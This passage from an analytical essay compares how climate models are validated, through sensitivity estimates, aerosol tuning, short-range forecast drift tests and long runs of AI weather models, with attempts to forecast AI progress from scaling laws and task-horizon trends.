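RealClimate (2019), a blog by climate scientists, took the 2020 study as evidence that current models are right "for mostly the right reasons". Some of the newest models give reason for doubt. In 2020, Mark Zelinka and colleagues found that 27 of them had sensitivities from 1.8 to 5.6°C, with ten above 4.5°C. The high values came mainly from a change in how the models represent clouds outside the tropics.

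Such a model can still match the past century well, because industry has also emitted particles (*aerosols*) that reflect sunlight and cool the Earth by an uncertain amount. Suppose one model warms by 0.5°C per unit of forcing and has a past forcing of 2 units after subtracting the effect of aerosols. Another warms by 0.8°C per unit but has stronger aerosol cooling, which leaves 1.25 units. Both reproduce 1°C of past warming, but when the forcing reaches 5 units, the first projects 2.5°C and the second 4°C. Rodwell and Palmer (2007), in *Using NWP to assess climate models*, cite earlier work in which sensitivities above 10°C could fit the temperature record if aerosols had offset most of the greenhouse warming until then.

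The American model CESM2 has a sensitivity of 5.3°C. Its developers reported in 2019 that part of the increase over the previous version came from changes they had made to reproduce the twentieth-century temperature trend. Jiang Zhu and colleagues later ran the model under the conditions of the last ice age. It simulated a world more than 11°C colder than before industrialisation, while geological evidence suggests about 6°C. They concluded that the model probably projects too much future warming as well.

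So a fit to one century of data can mislead in climate science too, even though climate models are built on physics. Climate scientists could find the mistake because they had evidence from a very different climate. In its 2021 assessment, the IPCC used observed warming and other evidence to constrain the models' temperature projections, instead of relying on a simple average of the models as it had before.

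Simple statistical methods have also been compared with climate models at shorter range. *Validation and Forecasting Accuracy in Models of Climate Change* (Fildes and Kourentzes, 2011) compared forecasts from a model at the UK's Hadley Centre with those from several statistical methods over periods of up to ten years. The statistical methods did well, and a weighted combination of forecasts did better than the climate model alone, which means the statistical forecasts contained information missing from the model's forecasts. Fildes and Kourentzes recommended combining the two.

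This is a valid criticism of decade-long climate forecasts, but it applies poorly to projections for 2100. Over ten years, greenhouse gases change the climate little compared with natural variation, and much of a forecast's accuracy depends on starting from the right ocean temperatures. Governments mostly want projections to compare high-emission and low-emission futures, which a method that only extends past temperatures can't do.

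### Testing a century with six hours of weather

Because climate outcomes take decades, scientists also test how a climate model simulates fast processes. They can run the model as a weather model, as the IPCC's *Shorter-Term Predictions Using Climate Models* explains, and compare its simulated clouds and convection with observations.

Rodwell and Palmer, at the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, used the first six hours of weather forecasts to test a model's physics. A forecast begins from a best estimate of the present atmosphere, which combines new observations with the previous forecast. If the model's physics were perfect, forecasts would drift from reality in random directions, so the average drift over many forecasts would be close to zero. A consistent drift, such as cooling every time, means some process in the model is too strong or too weak.

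They applied this to a well-known set of projections. In 2005, the climateprediction.net project reported results from about 2,000 versions of a British climate model, run on volunteers' home computers with different values for uncertain settings. Their climate sensitivities ranged from about 2°C to 12°C. According to Rodwell's *The benefits of a seamless approach to prediction*, every result above 6°C involved a fivefold reduction in the rate at which rising columns of moist air mix with the surrounding air.

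Rodwell and Palmer made the same change in their own model and forecast the weather four times a day through January 2005.

| | Standard model | Reduced mixing |
|---|---|---|
| Average temperature drift, per day | 0.38°C | 0.61°C |
| Error in simulating present-day climate (standard model = 1) | 1.00 | 1.39 |
| Rain over the Amazon region after five days (observed: 7.1 mm a day) | 5.8 mm | 6.1 mm |

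Reducing the mixing made the temperature drift 60% larger, whereas a typical update to the forecasting model barely changed it. But the altered model passed the usual test of simulating the present climate, with a smaller error than some versions the 2005 project had accepted. After five days, its rainfall over the Amazon region was slightly closer to the observations than the standard model's. By then other parts of the model had responded to the fault and partly hidden it. A shorter test could reveal more because those parts had not yet responded in the first hours.

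The test has limits, and Rodwell and Palmer acknowledged most of them. They used a different model from the 2005 project's, so their result can't narrow that project's range directly. Rodwell later wrote that the maximum sensitivity could be halved if the 2005 project's model had the same fault. The penalty for failing was also mild. When they used the drifts to weight an average of four model versions, the faulty version got a weight of 0.18 and the standard version got 0.28. Equal weights would have been 0.25.

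Passing the test is weaker evidence than failing it. Met Office researchers ran a similar test in 2020 on a newer British model with a sensitivity of about 5.5°C. The changes that had raised its sensitivity also improved the first six hours of its forecasts. That is evidence that the model's clouds had become more realistic in today's weather, but it doesn't establish how clouds will respond to several degrees of warming. The IPCC considers a sensitivity above 5°C very unlikely.

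A second proposal uses forecasts of the coming season. Palmer, Doblas-Reyes and colleagues (2008), in *Toward seamless prediction*, suggested correcting regional climate projections according to how well calibrated the same models' seasonal forecasts had been. Van Oldenborgh, Doblas-Reyes and colleagues note in *Verification of regional model trends* that seasonal forecasting systems tend to be overconfident.

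For example, a region might have a wet winter one year in three, while a climate model gives wet winters a 63% chance late in the century. If the model's past seasonal forecasts were about twice as far from one in three as the actual frequencies were, a simple version of the correction halves the 30-point difference and gives 48%.

Nobody can yet check such a correction against the actual climate late this century. Matsueda, Weisheimer and Palmer (2016) therefore tested the idea in *Calibrating Climate Change Time-Slice Projections with Estimates of Seasonal Forecast Reliability* by treating a detailed version of a model as the truth and a coarser version as the forecast. This test can reveal errors that come from the coarser grid, but not errors that both versions share.

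Both kinds of test depend on the same process driving the short-range and long-range results. Convection, for example, carries heat and moisture upwards both in this afternoon's thunderstorm and in the climate of 2100. But six hours of weather contain almost no information about ice sheets or how the deep ocean slowly absorbs heat. Palmer and colleagues compared the climate system to a chain that runs from clouds through global weather patterns to oceans, ice and living things, and is only as strong as its weakest link. Failing a short test reveals a weak link, but the slower links remain untested even if a model passes.

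### AI weather models run for two years

Since 2022, researchers have built weather models that learn from decades of past weather and contain no equations of physics. Some match or beat conventional forecasts up to about two weeks ahead. In *Can AI Weather Models Predict Beyond Two Weeks?*, Lehmann, Cheng and colleagues (2026) used nine of these models to forecast two years ahead, starting each six-hour forecast from the previous one.

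Five of the nine models *blew up*, meaning that some values grew exponentially until they made no physical sense. FourCastNet blew up after eight days, GenCast after about ten weeks and GraphCast after nine months or more, depending on the variable. A sixth, Pangu, stayed within bounds but stopped reproducing the seasons after about six months and settled into a state that no longer changed. Only Aurora, SFNO and DLESyM produced realistic weather with seasons for the full two years.

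Lehmann and colleagues trained small versions of Aurora and compared them at different stages of training. Error on the next forecast step fell steadily during training, but it was only moderately correlated with how well the model reproduced the seasons over four years. The version with the coarsest grid and the longest time step reproduced the seasons most accurately.

Even the stable models get their seasons from the date they are given rather than from physics. When the researchers gave Aurora the weather of 1 January but set the date to 1 June, its forecast moved to June weather within days. A version trained without dates remained stable but had no seasons. Aurora had learnt what usually happens in June, which is enough as long as future Junes resemble past ones.

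Gavin Schmidt (2024), in *¡AI Caramba!*, points out that the leading AI weather models have no climate sensitivity, because greenhouse gases are not among their inputs. Adding them wouldn't be enough, since the training data cover only a narrow range of greenhouse-gas levels. Tomorrow's weather mostly resembles something in the past 45 years of records, but with more greenhouse gas in the air, the climate of 2100 will not. Lehmann and colleagues say that their results don't address climate change.

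### The case for treating AI like the climate

An AI forecaster might answer that computing power plays the part of greenhouse gases. People can measure it and can forecast it separately, using the capacity of power stations and chip factories. The counterpart to the climate's response would be *scaling laws*, fitted curves that relate a model's error in training to the computing power, data and model size used. A projection could then estimate how capabilities would change if computing power followed a given path, which is how the AI Futures Project's newer model works in outline.

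The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes how OpenAI accurately predicted GPT-4's final training error by extending such a curve from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computing power. Epoch AI estimates that the largest feasible training run in 2030 will use about 10,000 times as much computing power as GPT-4's, so extending the curve to 2030 would mean extrapolating by about the same factor. Climate scientists can't experiment in this way because they have only one Earth. Its carbon dioxide concentration has risen from about 280 to 425 parts per million, or 0.6 of a doubling.

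AI forecasters could also copy Hausfather and colleagues' correction for inputs. At METR's original rate, task horizons doubled 1.76 times a year while training compute grew fourfold, or doubled twice, so task horizons doubled 0.88 times for each doubling of compute. The working-week horizon reported in November 2026 implies about 2.9 doublings over the preceding year. If compute had grown tenfold in that year, this ratio would still be about 0.88, and the faster pace would last only as long as compute kept growing that fast. If compute had grown fourfold as usual, the ratio would have risen to 1.45. A forecast of task horizons by date would score the same in both cases, but the two cases lead to different forecasts for the 2030s.

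This would be a better way to score long forecasts than using dates alone. The obstacle is mostly practical, because AI companies no longer publish how much computing power they use.

### Where the comparison fails

The weakest part of the case is the response. The physics that links carbon dioxide to heat is the same every year, but developers keep finding ways to get more from the same computing power, at a rate nobody can calculate in advance. If compute grew fourfold a year and efficiency sixfold, which is Ho and colleagues' very uncertain estimate, effective compute would grow 24-fold a year. On a logarithmic scale, less than half of that growth would come from compute, the part that people can forecast from chips and power.

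Training error also doesn't measure the ability to do a month of work. A scaling law predicts how well a model guesses the next piece of text. Predicting task horizons from that requires a second fitted relation, and predicting the automation of a job from task horizons requires a third. Climate projections also become less certain at steps like these, such as the step from global temperature to rainfall in one region.

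No known law limits AI capabilities the way conservation of energy limits warming. Physical limits on power and chips restrict how much computing developers can do, but not how much ability they can get from it. Climate models also contain fitted formulas, especially for clouds, and most of the disagreement between the models comes from these formulas. AI forecasts consist almost entirely of fitted formulas.

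Feedback may be the most important difference between climate and AI. In the climate, the feedback factor *f* stays below 1 because a hotter planet radiates more heat, so warming eventually stops. AI can speed up the research that produces better AI, and its revenue pays for more computing power, so the input is not really external. But research ideas become harder to find, and experiments need scarce chips. If these constraints are stronger than the feedback, progress speeds up by a limited amount; otherwise, each improvement leads to a larger one until some other resource runs out. METR's estimate of the speedup at Anthropic is far too imprecise to show which case applies.

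Random shocks also tend to last longer in AI than in the climate, so long-range AI forecasts benefit less from the main advantage of climate forecasts, which is that the signal outgrows the noise over time.

Climate models can also be tested against a much longer record than models of AI progress can. Hausfather and colleagues could check projections over periods of 16 to 40 years, and researchers could test models that had fitted the twentieth century against the last ice age. AI has a single history of a few years, so forecasters cannot test a model of AI progress on a different one.

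In some ways a trend line for task horizons is closer to the AI weather models than to a climate model. Its only input is the release date, which stands in for computing power, algorithms, spending and everything else that changed over the same years. Aurora uses the date in much the same way to produce June weather. Both work while the usual causes keep changing in step with the calendar, but neither can adjust if one of those causes stops.

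AI forecasters can still use the idea behind Rodwell and Palmer's test. *AI 2027* and similar forecasts depend on AI speeding up AI research, which has already begun and which researchers can measure directly. A benchmark score a year from now is a less direct test, because several errors can cancel and leave the right number, as they can for five-day rainfall over the Amazon. But measurements of today's speedup cover a period in which people still choose the research questions and check the results. The forecasts depend on the speedup continuing after people stop doing so, and on chip factories and power stations that take years to build.
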